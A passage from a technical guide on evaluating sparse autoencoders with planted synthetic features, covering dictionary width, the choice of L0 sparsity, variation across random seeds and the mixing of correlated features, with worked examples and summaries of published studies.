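| 200 latents, two copies of every feature | 100 | 1.00 |

Agreement peaks at the true number of features only if narrow SAEs merge features and the surplus latents of wide SAEs point in unrelated directions. If narrow SAEs instead learn the most frequent features, agreement is perfect at every width up to the true number. In Conjecture's planted data, the highest agreement seems to have come from SAEs with half as many latents as features, which fits the second case. The largest width at which agreement is still high is then a more useful estimate, but duplicate latents would make even that too large.

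### Pruning a dictionary that is too large

Another way to estimate the dictionary size, from work on classical dictionary learning, is based on how often each direction is used. In *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, Sulam, You and Zhu (2020) planted 70 directions in 50 dimensions and made 300 vectors, each a combination of three directions. They then learned dictionaries of 70 to 500 directions and repeated the experiment 20 times. Over part of that range, larger dictionaries came closer to the planted one. When there were too few vectors for the size of the dictionary, the error on new data rose again.

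Sulam and colleagues measured the average squared distance from each planted direction to the nearest learned one, ignoring sign. For unit vectors the squared distance equals $2(1 - |\cos|)$, so the measure favours large dictionaries in the same way as the planted-to-learned MMCS. For a fair comparison, they cut the large dictionaries back to the true size. In a dictionary of 100 directions learned from 500 vectors, each direction was either very close to a planted one or far from all of them, and the close ones were used much more often. Keeping only the 70 most used directions gave better recovery than learning 70 from the start.

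The use counts also indicated the true size, because the count for the least used direction dropped sharply once the dictionary had more than 70 directions. A surplus direction stood out because all the planted features were equally common, and 500 vectors with three features each give every planted direction about 21 uses. If firing rates differed a thousandfold, a rare planted feature could easily be used less than a surplus direction, and pruning would remove the planted feature instead.

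It is not clear why a larger dictionary helps. Sulam and colleagues suggested that with more starting directions, one is more likely to begin near each planted feature. But recovery got worse when they retrained using only the starting points of the directions they had kept, so this can't fully explain the benefit. Their algorithm also searches for a new sparse code for every vector, while an SAE uses a fixed encoder. The benefit was smaller when they used an L1 penalty or K-SVD, and it faded as they added noise. If the planted features fire at similar rates, an experimenter can still adapt the procedure by training an SAE with more latents than planted features, discarding the latents that rarely fire and scoring the rest.

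### From planted data to tiny language models

The interim report went on to apply its three methods to a language model with 31 million parameters. The SAEs worked on the activations of an MLP, the feed-forward network inside each layer, which here had 1,024 dimensions. None of the methods gave a clear answer:

- No latents died, even in an SAE with 102,400 of them.
- The loss dropped sharply at a width of about 1,024 and had a flat region at about 32,000, but no peak.
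- Agreement between SAEs of different widths never exceeded about 0.4.

The researchers took the absence of dead latents at face value and suggested that the model might represent more than 100,000 features, over 400 for each of the 256 dimensions that it passes from layer to layer. They stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. The SAEs' input had 1,024 dimensions, which gives a ratio of 100 features per dimension.

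In *Minor sparse coding update* (early 2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made the planted data harder and the language model much smaller. They kept 512 planted features but reduced the dimensions to 64, so there were eight features per dimension. This raised $\rho_{mm}$, the average largest overlap, from about 0.2 to about 0.4. They also made the firing rates follow a power law. The new language model's residual stream had only 16 dimensions, and its MLP activations had 64.

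This time the plots for the language model looked much more like those for the planted data. Sharkey and colleagues estimated, very tentatively, that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features. They also estimated, from a labelled subset, that about 600 latents had one easily described meaning, such as a full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". Of 31 randomly chosen latents on their slides, they marked six as having or possibly having several meanings.

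The suspected cause of the earlier mismatch was that the SAEs were severely undertrained. The update doesn't isolate that cause, because the planted data and the language model changed at the same time. The labels are also weak evidence for the number of features, since a latent can have a clear meaning while covering only part of a feature.

After an earlier replication of the planted-data results, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* repeated the language model test on a six-layer model with 128-dimensional MLP activations. Its main addition was to examine the individual cosines behind the average agreement, which formed two groups. Some latents had an almost identical partner in a larger SAE, and the rest had best cosines of about 0.25 to 0.4. A simulation with random vectors produced the same lower group. The chance formula from the section on scoring also gives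 an average best cosine in this range, about 0.31 for 4,096 random directions in 128 dimensions.

An average of 0.4 can therefore mean that a minority of latents recur almost exactly and the others match nothing. Most latents in the SAE with 512 had a close match in larger SAEs. Most latents in the SAE with 2,048 had no close match in an SAE with 4,096, and many of the unmatched ones were never used, but the number of close matches was still higher than at 512. Counting close matches is more informative than averaging, but here the count was still growing with both width and further training. It therefore gives at best a lower limit on the number of recurring directions, some of which could be the same merged features found again at every width.

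### SAEs that are too narrow on purpose

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a narrow SAE for SynthSAEBench because SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features, though the number of true features is unknown. They regard the resulting mixtures of features as the problem better architectures should solve, not as a flaw in the test.

Because the SAE has fewer latents than there are planted features, uniqueness, F1 and MCC measure only how cleanly it represents the features it has room for. This is why the perfect oracle reached an MCC of 1.0 at this width. Coverage of the planted dictionary cannot exceed 25 per cent unless one latent counts as a match for several features, and the experimenter should report coverage as a share of that maximum.

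It is also less clear which features the SAE should have found. Chanin assumes that an SAE of this width learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent ones, which are the 2,688 features in the top three levels of the trees and 1,408 of the 8,192 at the lowest level. This cutoff is useful for designing controls, such as checking whether an SAE seems to detect features it should have no room for. But the features just below the cutoff are nearly as frequent as those just above it, so a latent that cleanly represents one of them is hardly a mistake. Matching each latent against all 16,384 features avoids penalising such latents.

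On average, about 9 of the 34 features active in each vector have no latent, but they still add structured noise to the SAE's input. Even an SAE with perfect latents for the other 25 cannot reconstruct the whole vector, and training can reduce the remaining error by tilting latents towards the features left out.

A low score on the standard benchmark may therefore come from the SAE's width alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from the imperfect recovery that SAE architectures and training are the bottleneck, since the linear model holds exactly in their data. Their experiments vary the overlap, correlation, firing rates, strengths and hierarchy, but keep the width at 4,096, so they don't measure how much of the failure would remain with enough latents. To find out, an experimenter can train a second SAE with 16,384 latents on the same data, or plant only 4,096 features and keep the same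 SAE. The second option takes less compute, but it also reduces the overlap between features and the true L0, so the SAE's sparsity setting has to change too.

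## Setting the sparsity level

Researchers usually treat L0, the average number of active latents, as a matter of preference. They train SAEs at several L0 values and plot reconstruction error against L0, because they expect fewer active latents to be easier to interpret and more active latents to reconstruct better. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used planted features to test whether L0 also changes which directions an SAE learns. The SAEs recovered the planted dictionary when their L0 matched the true L0, and learned mixtures of features when it was too low or too high.

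### Why too low an L0 mixes features

Their small model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions and a true L0 of 2. Feature 0 is correlated with each of the other four, at +0.4 in one version and −0.4 in another. The SAEs use BatchTopK, which allows a fractional L0 because it limits the number of active latents over a whole batch. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five features. With L0 set to 1.8, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the correct solution, but the SAE moved away from it. The latents for features 1 to 4 picked up a positive component of feature 0 when the correlation was positive and a negative one when it was negative.

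A simplified case shows why. Suppose features 0 and 1 each fire in 40 per cent of vectors at strength 1, and feature 0 never gets a latent of its own. The SAE can then rebuild feature 0 in only two ways. The decoder bias can add a fixed amount of $d_0$ to every vector, and latent 1 can include some amount $w$ of $d_0$, which appears whenever feature 1 fires. With a bias, the squared error is lowest when $w$ is the difference between how often feature 0 fires with feature 1 and how often it fires without it:

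| Correlation | Feature 0 fires, given feature 1 | Feature 0 fires, given no feature 1 | Best $w$ with a bias | Best $w$ without a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 0.64 | 0.24 | +0.40 | +0.64 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.56 | −0.40 | +0.16 |

In the last row, the bias adds 0.56 of feature 0 to every vector. That is too much when feature 1 fires, so latent 1 subtracts 0.40. In the actual experiment, only about one in ten firings went without a latent, so the mixing was weaker, but its sign followed the same rule.

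Further runs on the small model are consistent with the table. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 at an L0 of 1.8, the mixing grew with the size of the correlation and disappeared at zero. When they kept the correlation at 0.4 or −0.4 and lowered L0 from 2.0 to 1.7, the mixing grew steadily. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the planted features. Letting the features overlap made the results noisier but did not change the signs.

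### What differs when L0 is too high

The larger model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, a random correlation matrix and a true L0 of 11. Feature 0 fires most often and feature 49 least often, and strengths average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at an L0 of 5, 11 and 18, on 15 million vectors each. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst. At 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

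The cause is different at an L0 of 18. When L0 is too low, the planted dictionary reconstructs the data worse than a mixed one, but when L0 is too high, many dictionaries reconstruct it equally well. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1)$, and an SAE has decoder directions (1, 0) and (−0.2, 0.98). When feature 2 fires alone at strength 1, the SAE can reconstruct it exactly by activating the first latent at about 0.20 and the second at about 1.02. This uses two latents for one feature, so a tight limit on L0 would rule it out. With a loose limit, the reconstruction loss is as low for these decoder directions as for the planted ones.

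An earlier post on the same problem, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, shows both effects in a model with 20 features, 19 of them positively correlated with the first. The true L0 is about 5. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed the first feature into all the other latents and had no separate latent for it. At 6, a few latents were slightly wrong, and at 8, most were wrong, with no consistent pattern in either case. Rare features were worst affected when L0 was too high, and frequent features when it was too low.

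The post also reports training an SAE on the sum of two reconstruction losses, computed with 4 and 8 active latents. With equal weights, the SAE still mixed the first feature into other latents. It recovered all 20 features when the 8-latent loss had 20 times as much weight, although neither 4 nor 8 was the correct sparsity level. This is probably because the 8-latent loss excludes dictionaries that cannot represent every active feature, and the small 4-latent term then favors the sparsest of the rest. The result comes from a single simple model, so the same weights may not work elsewhere.

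Bal found that L1 SAEs also recover features poorly when too many latents are active. In the toy network described earlier, with about one represented feature active per vector, L1 SAEs with 14.7 active latents matched 15 per cent of the features, close to the chance level of 11 per cent, while those with 4.4 active latents matched 77 per cent. The SAEs that matched more features had more than four times the reconstruction loss.

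### The flaw in sparsity–reconstruction plots

To find out why the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had not learned the planted features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took the SAE trained at an L0 of 11, which had learned them, and limited it to 5 active latents. On 100,000 vectors, the SAE trained at 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the one limited to 5 had an error of 4.88. An SAE that minimises reconstruction error at this L0 therefore has to deviate from the planted features.

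The figure of 4.88 is about what omitted features alone would produce. On average, six of the eleven active features get no latent. These are mostly the weaker ones, with a mean squared strength of about 0.8, so omitting six gives an error of about 4.8. The comparison is slightly unfair to the planted dictionary, because its bias was fitted for an L0 of 11 and does not compensate for the omitted features. By a rough calculation, refitting the bias would reduce the error by about 0.8, leaving it still far above 2.73.

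A sparsity–reconstruction plot shows reconstruction against L0, and researchers prefer the SAE that reconstructs better at the same L0. By this standard, they would reject the planted dictionary, which is the correct answer, at every L0 clearly below the true one. The gap is widest at the lowest levels. With one or two active latents, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the planted dictionary, although their latents barely resembled the planted features. A companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, notes that a paper on SAE architectures would have to conclude from these results that the planted dictionary was inferior.

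The plot is also unreliable above the true L0, where reconstruction can improve while recovery gets worse, as in Bal's results. Reconstruction error is a fair way to compare dictionaries only near the true L0, which is unknown for a real model.

### Two theorems on low L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that limiting L0 favors latents that mix features. Both of their theorems assume perpendicular features, one latent per feature, identical encoder and decoder weights, and no biases.

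The first theorem covers two features and an SAE that can activate only one latent at a time. If the features ever fire together, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes them. In the paper's example, feature 1 fires alone in 40 per cent of vectors, both features fire in another 40 per cent, and the rest are empty. At strength 1, the planted dictionary has an expected error of 0.4. Tilting the first latent towards feature 2 reduces the error to about 0.15. If one latent represents feature 1 and the other is a composed latent for the pair, the error is zero.

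The second theorem extends this to a TopK SAE and any number of features, provided the features' strengths vary continuously. If some vectors contain more active features than the SAE is allowed to use, the planted dictionary is not even a local minimum, because tilting a latent slightly towards an omitted feature lowers the error. This fits the small experiment, in which training led away from the correct solution.

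The theorems require only that features sometimes fire together, so they apply to uncorrelated features too, yet the experiments found no mixing at zero correlation. The bias in the paper's SAEs probably explains the difference, since in the table above a bias reduces the best $w$ for independent features from 0.40 to zero. The paper also applies the second theorem to negative mixing, but without a bias, only tilting towards the omitted feature reduces the error.

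The second theorem's condition applies to individual vectors, but the true L0 is an average across vectors. In the 50-feature model, roughly half the vectors contain more than 11 active features. A TopK SAE with $k = 11$ activates too few latents for those vectors and too many for most of the others. BatchTopK largely avoids this problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to hold for TopK too, but setting $k$ to the true L0 may not be enough for TopK unless every vector has the same number of active features.

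### Changing L0 during training

An SAE that starts with too low an L0 may not learn the right features even after the L0 is corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature model, starting each above or below the correct L0 of 11 and moving it linearly to 11 over the first 25,000 steps. The SAE that started at 20 recovered the planted features. The one that started at 2 did not fully recover them, even though it spent the rest of its training at 11. They concluded that too low an L0 can leave an SAE permanently in a poor local minimum.

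This makes it safer to approach the target from above. It also means that the schedule can cause a poor score even at the right L0, which the experimenter can check by retraining with L0 fixed from the start.

### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked for a sign of mixing that does not require a planted dictionary. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions. For $L$ latents with directions $w_i$ scaled to unit length, it is

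$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{L(L-1)} \sum_{i<j} |w_i \cdot w_j|.$$

If several latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more similar. Suppose two latents represent different perpendicular features, and each also has a component of 0.3 along a third feature. Their cosine is then $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, compared with zero for clean latents. A third theorem in the paper shows that, with perpendicular features, mixing one shared feature into two or more latents always raises $c_{dec}$ above its value for the planted dictionary. The theorem does not cover the irregular mixtures that appear when L0 is too high, so the evidence for that case is experimental.

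In the 50-feature model, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value. It rose steeply below that and slowly above it. An earlier version of the paper used a different score, based on how strongly the decoder directions project onto training vectors. That score was also lowest at 11. For JumpReLU SAEs, $c_{dec}$ was again lowest near the true L0, and a wide range of penalty weights tended to produce an L0 close to that value.

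Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then made the problem harder in two ways:

- **Superposition.** They put the 50 features into 40 dimensions and trained five seeds at each L0. The minimum was still roughly at the true L0.
- **Too few latents.** They trained SAEs with 25 latents on the original 50 features. Such an SAE should learn the 25 most frequent features, whose own true L0 is 7.6, and $c_{dec}$ was lowest there. The latents were also cleanest near 7.6, but still contained parts of the features left out, because a shortage of latents causes mixing of its own.

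Superposition weakens the signal because the planted directions already have nonzero cosines with each other. In 40 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.13, and adding a shared component of 0.3 to both raises it only to about 0.15. In 768 dimensions, adding the same component raises it from 0.03 to 0.09. The measure should therefore work better in large models than in small tests, if enough pairs of latents share a feature.

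$c_{dec}$ cannot detect every wrong dictionary. In the composed-features experiment, for example, it would be identical for the composed and the planted directions. And if features fire independently, a low L0 may cause no systematic mixing for $c_{dec}$ to detect.

In BatchTopK SAEs for layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2b, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200, close to where the SAEs did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. At layer 5, $c_{dec}$ stayed near its minimum over a wide range of L0, and the SAEs scored best at the low end of that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is too low.

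### Reaching a chosen L0 with a penalty

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts the penalty weight after every batch so that L1 and JumpReLU SAEs reach a target L0 on SynthSAEBench. It keeps a running average of L0, raising the weight when the average is above the target and lowering it when the average is below. Each adjustment is at most 0.03 per cent, and it is 100 times smaller when L0 is already moving towards the target, which prevents overshooting.

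The controller relies on a stronger penalty lowering L0, which does not always happen. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and trained L1 SAEs with 256 latents at five penalty weights, with 20 seeds each. About six features were active per vector, but the SAEs used 75 to 122 latents, with the highest counts at the two strongest penalties. Reconstruction was nearly perfect and recovery was poor throughout. The median best cosine was 0.47 at the weakest penalty, peaked at 0.73 at the second strongest, and fell to 0.58 at the strongest. Doubling the training time at the peak made almost no difference.

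These penalties may all have been too weak. After adjusting for the different loss formulas and feature strengths, even the strongest was less than half the lower limit of the range that worked in Conjecture's 2022 sweep. The drop at the strongest penalty casts doubt on whether a larger one would have fixed the problem, but Plascencia's main grid is not enough to tell. Plascencia also counted any activation above $10^{-8}$, so many of the active latents may have contributed very little. An experimenter can't infer much about sparsity from a penalty weight without measuring the L0 it produces.

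### Choosing L0 in a new test

1. **Measure the true L0.** Use a large sample, because published rates can be unreliable. The rates given for the 50-feature model add up to 9.9, but the planted dictionary's error of 4.88 fits the reported 11. The rates given for the 20-feature model imply about 6.3, not 5.
2. **Adjust for the width.** If the SAE has fewer latents than there are planted features, count only the most frequent features that it has room for. On SynthSAEBench this lowers the target for 4,096 latents from 34 to about 25, the level that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found suitable for most SAEs.
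3. **Choose how to enforce it.** Use BatchTopK unless every vector has the same number of active features. With a penalty, use a controller and confirm the final L0 on new data.
4. **Start at the target or above it.** If L0 changes during training, lower it gradually and leave enough steps at the final level.
5. **Train on both sides of the target.** *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) plants exactly eight active features per vector and trains TopK SAEs at 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 32, which covers both kinds of failure.
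6. **Select by recovery.** Plot the share of planted features recovered against L0, and put precision and recall beside it, since a higher L0 tends to raise recall while lowering precision.
7. **Add two reference curves.** One is the reconstruction error of the frozen-decoder SAE described earlier, trained separately at each L0, which shows where the limit on L0 rewards a wrong dictionary. The other is $c_{dec}$, whose minimum should be near the target. If it is not, the experimenter has found a kind of data on which the measure would mislead someone who could not see the planted features.

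## Repeating runs with different seeds

An SAE with a suitable width and L0 can still miss a planted feature in one run and find it in the next, because the initial weights and the order of the training data are random. Repeating the run with other seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. The experimenter can also check whether two runs learned the same dictionary, which doesn't require planted features. Researchers use this check on language models, and planted data can show how closely agreement between runs correlates with recovery of the planted features.

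### What agreement between runs can show

Two SAEs that both recover the planted dictionary exactly must agree with each other, but two that recover it approximately can differ more from each other than either does from the planted dictionary. A latent with a cosine of 0.9 to a planted feature is about 26 degrees away from it. Latents from two runs can be off by 26 degrees in opposite directions, which makes the cosine between them only 0.62. If their errors point in unrelated directions, as they usually would in many dimensions, the cosine is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

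Runs with different seeds can agree on a wrong solution, so agreement does not prove that they recovered the planted features. In the two-feature example from the section on sparsity, an SAE that activates one latent at a time reaches zero error by using one latent for feature 1 and the other for features 1 and 2 together. Every run that reaches this minimum learns the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), so these runs agree perfectly no matter how many seeds are used. Yet no latent represents feature 2, whose highest cosine similarity with any latent is 0.71.

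### Scores for a pair of runs

Song and colleagues measure agreement by applying the MCC to two learned dictionaries instead of a learned dictionary and a planted one. This pairwise MCC has the same chance levels as the ordinary MCC, so a random pair of dictionaries gives a useful baseline.

Other scores classify individual latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, counts a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both match those of the same latent in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), gives each latent a reappearance rate, the share of other runs that contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

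### Agreement and recovery on planted data

Song and colleagues compared the two kinds of MCC for TopK SAEs of different widths, with $k$ set to the true number of active features:

| Planted features | Latents | MCC with planted features | Pairwise MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With equal numbers of features and latents, pairwise MCC and the planted score also rose together during training, over five seeds. Song and colleagues concluded that pairwise MCC can stand in for the planted score when the true features are unknown. Standard SAEs scored 0.63 in the same test, which may be partly because the planted strengths were Gaussian and therefore negative half the time. With only one latent per feature, a ReLU SAE can't represent both signs of every feature, while the TopK encoder in the paper's proof keeps negative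 values.

When the SAE had twice as many latents as features, agreement between runs fell although recovery stayed high. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can match one feature well, and different runs learn different ones. The scores also differ because the planted MCC uses only the best 80 pairs, while the pairwise MCC includes all 160 latents. If 80 latents agreed at 0.9 and the other 80 at 0.6, the pairwise score would be 0.75 even though every planted feature had a good match in both runs.

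The result for the narrow SAE is harder to interpret because the chance level is high. Song and colleagues ran a version of this test in 20 dimensions and got scores of 0.74 and 0.62. Random directions would score about 0.67 and 0.56, or slightly less with one-to-one matching.

They then divided the 800 features into equal groups and drew all the active features in a vector from one group. As the number of groups rose from 1 to 100, pairwise MCC rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but planted MCC stayed at about 0.74. So agreement can improve without a gain in recovery. With 100 groups, each group had eight features and eight were active at a time, so the whole group always fired together. Because the strengths were Gaussian, many other sets of eight directions would generate the same data. Planted MCC stayed level even though the data could not determine the features, so it is weak evidence of recovery.

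#### Unequal firing rates

In another version, ten groups of 80 features appeared at Zipfian rates. The number of latents matched to a group grew roughly as its rate to the power 1.4, so common groups had a larger share of the latents than of the vectors. For a Zipf exponent of 1, the fitted curve gives the most common group about 36 of the 80 latents (45 per cent), although it supplies 34 per cent of the vectors. The rarest group supplies 3.4 per cent of the vectors and gets fewer than two latents. Recovery was also better for common groups.

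To imitate the long tail of rare concepts in language, Song and colleagues planted 400,000 features in 50,000 groups of eight (one figure caption gives 5,000 features). Latents that fired more often agreed more closely across runs, and this trend was stronger in wider SAEs. The test measures only agreement between runs, not recovery of the planted features. Each group again fires as a whole, and with so many features in 20 dimensions, even a random direction has an absolute cosine of about 0.85 with its nearest planted feature.

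#### The wrong sparsity

Song and colleagues also varied $k$ from 2 to 16 with eight active features per vector. The planted MCC peaked at $k = 8$, falling sharply at lower values and slowly at higher ones. They warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean that $k$ is too low and every run finds the same incomplete dictionary. But their data had only eight dimensions, where sparse codes are unique only up to four active features, so the height of the peak means little.

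### How often individual features change status

Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, tested whether the same planted features count as recovered in every run. They planted 384 features as random directions in 100 dimensions. Each training vector combined three equally likely, equally strong features and had length 1. They trained SAEs with 1,024 latents using three different seeds. Changing the seed changed the initial weights and the training vectors but not the planted dictionary. A feature counted as recovered if a latent had an absolute cosine of at least 0.927 with it, a threshold derived from the angles between the planted features.

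| After 10,000 steps | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features above 0.8 | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Features above 0.927 | 25% | 33% | 22% |
| Average best cosine | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.901 |

The average barely changed between seeds, but 55 per cent of the features passed the stricter threshold in some runs and failed it in others. If each run had recovered features at random, at the rates in the table, the figure would be 59 per cent. Knowing that a feature passed this threshold in one run therefore gives almost no help in predicting whether it will pass in the next. This is partly to be expected, because these features differ only in their overlaps and most of their cosines lie close to the threshold. At the 0.8 threshold, nearly every feature passed in every run.

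The stopping time affected recovery more than the seed did. After 5,000 steps, 66 to 69 per cent of the features had passed the stricter threshold, and further training made recovery worse.

Tajfar and Tajfar also proved conditions under which a feature recovered in one dictionary must be recovered in another. The simplest condition is based on angles, with a planted feature counted as recovered if a latent is within 22 degrees of it (a cosine of at least 0.927). If a latent in the first dictionary is 15 degrees from the feature, any direction within 7 degrees of that latent is within 22 degrees of the feature. A second dictionary containing such a direction must therefore also recover the feature.

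These certificates were never wrong in the tests, and they covered many features when the second dictionary was a slightly noisy copy of the first. Between separately trained SAEs, they confirmed none of the recovered features. Even between two checkpoints of the same run, the latents near a typical feature moved by 21 to 22 degrees, while typical margins were 3 to 5 degrees. Computing the certificates also requires the planted features and both dictionaries, so for now they are useful for explaining when a verdict is safe but cannot replace a second run.

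### Explanations from language models

Agreement between seeds varies widely on language models. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. They attribute the differences to the many local minima of the SAE loss.

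On planted data, the frozen-decoder comparison described earlier can test whether local minima explain the disagreement between runs. They do only if the runs that disagree have a higher loss than the SAE with the planted directions.

The studies conflict over which SAEs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, while Song and colleagues measured a pairwise MCC of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for standard SAEs on Pythia-160M. Many latents in the standard SAEs rarely or never fired, which lowered the average. With planted features, one could compute agreement between runs with and without such latents and check which score better tracks recovery of the planted features.

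#### Unstable latents in shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their initial weights. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The unstable latents fired less often and contributed little to reconstruction. Together, though, they lay in a lower-dimensional region that was similar from run to run, which suggests that different runs learn different directions within the same region.

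They tested this idea with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them in general position and 20 in a single plane. Each vector was the sum of eight features at strength 1. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so a vector's sparse code in that plane is unique only if at most one of the 20 features is active, and about half the vectors contain two or more.

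Random variation in the latents' directions within the plane cannot fully explain the low rate. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and 20 random directions in a plane would almost always include one within that angle of any given direction. If the SAEs used about 20 latents for the plane, many of these must have bunched together, died or pointed partly out of the plane.

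The data also contained information about the planted features that the SAEs did not use. Gerasimov and colleagues took vectors in which exactly one unstable latent fired, removed the contribution of the stable latents, and clustered what was left. The cluster centres were closer to the 20 planted features than the original latents were. An experimenter could extend the test by varying how many features in the plane fire together, to see whether the latents become stable when most vectors contain only one of these features.

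#### Crowded latents

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable, though they had expected the opposite. They measured crowding by a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82 per cent of the time. Firing frequency separated the two groups less well, at 61 per cent.

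Crowded regions may represent important concepts that every run learns, or they may contain more directions that pass the matching threshold by accident. Lim and colleagues argue that the matches are not accidental, because matched latents fired on the same text, with a median correlation of 0.90. But latents that learned the same wrong mixture would also fire together, and a component shared by several latents would make them look crowded.

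Planted data could distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter would plant some features in tight groups, with cosine similarities of perhaps 0.6 within each group, and others far from any neighbour, giving all of them the same firing rates and strengths. If SAEs recover the grouped features more reliably, crowding itself helps. If the crowded latents reappear across seeds without matching any planted feature, the runs are producing the same error. Independent random directions are a poor test because they are all about equally crowded.

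### Choosing and reporting the seeds

The number of seeds depends on the claim. Three to five are often enough for an average score, as the small differences in the averages of Tajfar and Tajfar suggest. Claims about individual features need many more. If every run recovers a feature, the lowest recovery rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is:

| Runs, all successful | Lowest compatible recovery rate |
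|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Twenty runs of the recommended SynthSAEBench training take five to seven hours on one GPU. Comparing runs in pairs does not reduce the number of runs needed. Five runs give ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each run appears in four of them.

The experimenter should also decide which kind of randomness to vary:

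- **Initial weights only.** The planted dictionary, the training vectors and their order stay fixed. Differences then come from the starting point. The three language model studies by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues work this way, and Lim and colleagues note that a shared data order probably makes runs easier to match.
- **Initial weights and training vectors.** This adds the luck of the sample, which matters most for rare features.
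- **The planted dictionary.** New directions show whether a result depends on one particular set of overlaps. Agreement between runs is meaningful only within the same planted dictionary, so a good design uses several dictionaries with several SAE seeds for each.

Software can reuse a seed without the experimenter noticing. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection had the same initialisation seed, and they suspect this explains why another team could match latents across layers.

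The average recovery rate and its standard deviation can hide differences between features. Suppose four runs each recover two of four planted features. They may recover the same two every time, or a different pair each time so that every feature appears in two runs. In both cases the average is 50 per cent and the standard deviation is zero. In the first case something about the missing features makes them hard to learn, while in the second all four are learnable and combining the runs would find them all.

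*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds, the share of dead latents and the rate of duplicates along with the reconstruction loss. A test with planted features can also report how many runs recovered each feature, and the mean and standard deviation of its best cosine similarity across runs. A histogram of these run counts, split by firing rate, shows how many features were recovered in every run, in only some runs, or in none. Drawing the histogram at two similarity thresholds, such as 0.8 and 0.9, shows whether recovery really depends on the seed or only appears to because the similarities are close to the cutoff.

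## Testing with correlated features

Once an SAE consistently recovers independent features, the experimenter can make some of them fire together and see what changes. The section on sparsity showed that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low. Having too few latents has a similar effect, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied on planted features in *Feature Hedging*. If an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, the latent for that feature also includes a positive or negative component of the other. The paper calls this feature hedging.

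### One latent and two features

Their simplest experiment has two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, both with strength 1, and an SAE with a single latent. Feature 1 fires in 25 per cent of vectors. A correct latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2. Chanin and colleagues changed only how often feature 2 fires with and without feature 1:

| Case | Feature 2 fires, given feature 1 | Feature 2 fires, given no feature 1 | Firing correlation | What the latent learned | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
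|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only | Not needed |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 | No |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.13 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | Yes |
| Anticorrelated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.11 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 | No |

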